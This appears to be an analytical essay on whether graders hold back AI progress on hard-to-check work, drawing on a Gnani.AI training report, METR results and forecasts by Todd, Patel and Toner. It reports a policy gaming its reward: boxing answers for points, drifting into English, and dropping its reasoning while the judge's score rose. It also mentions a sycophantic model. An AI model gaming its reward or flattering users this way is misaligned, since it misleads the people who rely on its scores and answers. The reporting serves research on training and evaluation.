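Developers seldom publish enough to show how much of a model's reward came from a judge. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) are unusually open in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, which describes a 32-billion-parameter model from Gnani.AI that works in English and eight Indian languages, along with several experimental versions that the company did not release.

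The released version was trained only on tasks with a definite standard of success: solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, and producing correctly formatted data and sequences of software commands. Its accuracy on a set of 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51% to 86%. About 94% of that gain came from putting the final answer in a marked box more often, as the test requires. Among answers that used the box, accuracy barely changed.

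Training also made the model less likely to answer in the language of the question, which no part of the reward required. In a test where the model answers questions about a passage in an Indian language, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and its score fell from 36.5 to 17.2. Answers in English had earned more reward on average. In a separate run that rewarded using the right language, the score rose to 50.4, though that run also differed in other ways. A mechanical check can therefore leave out something important, just as a rubric can.

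The team then built on that second run by training on open-ended requests, with a 26-billion-parameter LLM as the judge. Two other models wrote the answers in the judge's training data, and a third picked the better answer in each of over 98,000 pairs. On RM-Bench, a standard test for graders, the judge scored 90.8, compared with 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter model. Nobody checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

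The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so the team arranged the answers in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16. Each answer appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancels any bias the judge has toward one position.

This training raised the policy's scores on tests with answer keys by 13 points in programming and 9 in general knowledge, so a judged reward can also improve checkable skills. Part of the gain may have come simply from the policy leaving fewer answers empty or unfinished, as it did on most of the tests.

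The policy also became wordier. When a test called for a bare phrase, it answered in a sentence, which lowered its scores by 24 to 38 points even though its answers contained the right phrase about as often as before. It also became worse at following some requests. When asked to translate into English, it used the Latin alphabet only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the original text.

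The most striking failure concerned the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer. The judge saw only the answer, so the length of the reasoning drifted, and the team tried three ways of controlling it:

| Rule for reasoning length | Result |
|---|---|
| A bonus for the shortest reasoning | Average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score rose |
| A target, with penalties on both sides | Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the policy lost more than 25 points on competition mathematics |
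| A penalty only above a generous limit | The judge's score held up, and the rule did not pull the policy towards a particular length |

The bonus caused the reasoning to collapse, and the judge did not prevent it. The answers kept scoring well after the reasoning had disappeared, so the judge's score did not show that the policy might be losing a skill it needed for other work.

Raj and colleagues also tried to protect such skills by taking 30% of the prompts from mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. As *DAPO* proposed, the team's software discarded any group of answers that all received the same score. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will be right 44% of the time. The software discarded 35% to 49% of the groups with known answers but none of the judged groups, because the judge always had to name a winner. The judge's share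 of the training rose from the intended 70% to about 80%, and the team abandoned the run after 30 steps. Some of the judge's extra influence was probably noise, because it had to pick a winner even when two answers were equally good.

A repair after training worked better. The team had the policy answer new prompts and trained it to match the word-by-word probabilities of the version from before it was trained with the judge. The policy recovered 81% of what it had lost on six tests and kept about three quarters of its gains in programming and mathematics.

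### Whether hard-to-check abilities are lagging

If graders hold models back, models should improve more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to check than at mathematics and programming. Todd argues that models are improving quickly at these harder-to-check tasks and are only a couple of years behind. On this view, sceptics see that models are worse at such tasks and wrongly conclude that they are not improving.

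Law is one of Todd's main examples. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work from Harvey, a legal AI company. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled during the year. In finance, the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, he said it was doing work that had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months.

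Scores like Harvey's can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a legal task has 20 requirements and a model has to meet all of them. If it meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 1% of tasks. At 90% it will complete 12%, and at 95% it will complete 36%. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, gives a real example, in which 12 models from a three-year period tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The apparently new ability continued a trend that finer scoring would have revealed years earlier. The earliest models were so far from a right answer that a test could not measure any progress, and researchers at the time could have mistaken the task for one that nobody can check.

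The evidence from writing is harder to interpret. Todd reports that about 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that they brought in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. They earned less than half as much per title as other books. People will buy such books, but AI also makes books cheap to produce, so the number published is weak evidence of their quality. Readers in a *New York Times* quiz preferred AI text to passages by famous authors slightly more than half the time, and models have steadily improved in Text Arena, where people compare creative writing side by side. Because people made these judgments, they avoid the errors that LLM judges share. But they are also quick preferences of the kind that reward models learn to predict, and the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it too.

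Other benchmarks use slower or more objective grading. LMCA compares a model's marks with those of experts. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI and human work on real freelance projects, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains. Todd also cites a test of "research taste" that needs no judge. The model designs experiments to improve a result, such as a fine-tuned model's performance, and a model with better taste gets the same result with less compute. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026. The test covers only taste that soon leads to a measurable result, whereas the proposals in TASTE were for research that nobody had run.

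Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, gives two of the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result is strong evidence of a gap because the graders would have used the work themselves, but it doesn't show how fast the gap is closing. Models had also completed none of Harvey's legal tasks in March.

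Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Benchmark trends also call for caution more generally. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that people design benchmarks to run quickly and often, which favours tidy, self-contained tasks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on one of OpenAI's benchmarks while AI's effect on the economy was still small.

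### Practice as well as checking

The grader is not necessarily the cause of slow improvement. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why models had been so slow to learn to use a computer by clicking and typing. A program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, yet progress in computer use had been much slower than in programming.

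Patel answers that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning a model can attempt it thousands of times from the same starting point. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but they can't let those agents practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but this takes a lot of work. Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data. The argument about grindability is close to Karpathy's conditions for practice, which Willison (2025) quotes.

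Patel's argument separates two properties that people often treat as one:

| | Easy to repeat | Hard to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick to check** | Mathematics, programming | Ordering from a live website |
| **Slow or hard to check** | Essays, stories, legal memos | Running a business, winning an election |

The fairest way to test whether graders are the bottleneck is to compare mathematics with essays or stories. A model can practise all of these as often as its developers like, and they differ mainly in how well anyone can grade the result. Business and politics make a poor test because each attempt takes years and happens only once, which could by itself make them slow to learn. Patel thinks models will have to learn such work from far fewer examples than they need now, perhaps while doing the job.

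Even the comparison between mathematics and stories is imperfect. Companies have probably put much more effort into mathematics and programming than into stories, partly because those subjects are easy to grade and partly because programming sells.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

Training on other tasks could also make models good at work that nobody can grade well. In spring 2025, Helen Toner wrote in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that progress depended on where else developers could grade answers automatically and how far the resulting skills would carry over to other tasks. She wrote that AI would keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of these went well.

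Toner saw some spillover already. Models trained mainly on mathematics and code had learned to notice mistakes and backtrack, and to break problems into parts, which should help with almost any kind of reasoning. Toner guessed that automatic grading would apply to only a small part of the work people want done, but that spillover would be strong enough for hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to cover much of the rest. The experiments with small amounts of expert input give this guess some support, since a few thousand critiques taught a grader a great deal about one kind of story.

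Nobody could predict how far spillover would go, and in June 2026 Patel still called it an open question. Patel saw one hint of a limit in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short texts may do worse on long ones. If skills do not fully carry over from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office tasks to building a company. Patel admitted that this might be reading too much into the remark.

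By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this was most of a decade away. Patel changed this estimate mainly because AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants that AI has been best at the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields.

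Patel's new forecast assumes that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well, not that judgement has become easy to train. A laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new method trains better models, and it can find out by running it. AI could then improve AI models, which would learn the remaining skills. Todd also relies on AI improving AI, arguing that finding better learning algorithms is probably a checkable task.

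The difficulty is deciding what counts as a better model. AI researchers who choose methods by their results on tests with answer keys will find methods that improve those results. Whether those methods also produce better fiction or legal advice depends on whether the gains carry over to such tasks, or on a grader that judges them directly. A method that lets models learn from far fewer examples would help in both cases, because experts could then supply enough examples.

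Patel (2026) replied to critics later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel still held, as in June, that today's models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive at work, but had changed position on how soon AI research would fix the problem.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

When a new model does better at legal work, at least four things may have helped. Each would need its own experiment:

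| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| A better grader | Train the same model on the same prompts with the old and new graders |
| A larger or better pretrained model | Give the old and new models the same further training |
| More expert data | Repeat the training without the new expert examples |
| Transfer from checkable tasks | Train only on mathematics and code, then test on legal work |

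Researchers have run experiments like these on small models, but outsiders cannot run them on the leading commercial ones. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks, but Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade such tasks automatically on a large scale, or whether training on mathematics and code meant the model needed only a little practice on them.

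The causes also affect one another, since a better pretrained model usually makes a better judge. Rapid progress on hard-to-check work therefore does not refute even the strong form of the bottleneck claim. If every policy stopped improving at the limit of what its grader could discern, each new generation of models could still be better than the last because it would have a better grader.

Slow progress would be just as ambiguous, because scores also depend on how answers are formatted. In Gnani.AI's experiments, one model could still find the right phrase but lost up to 38 points for putting it in a sentence, and another gained 35 points largely by putting its answers in a box. Someone has to read the answers as well as the scores to learn whether a model's judgement has changed.
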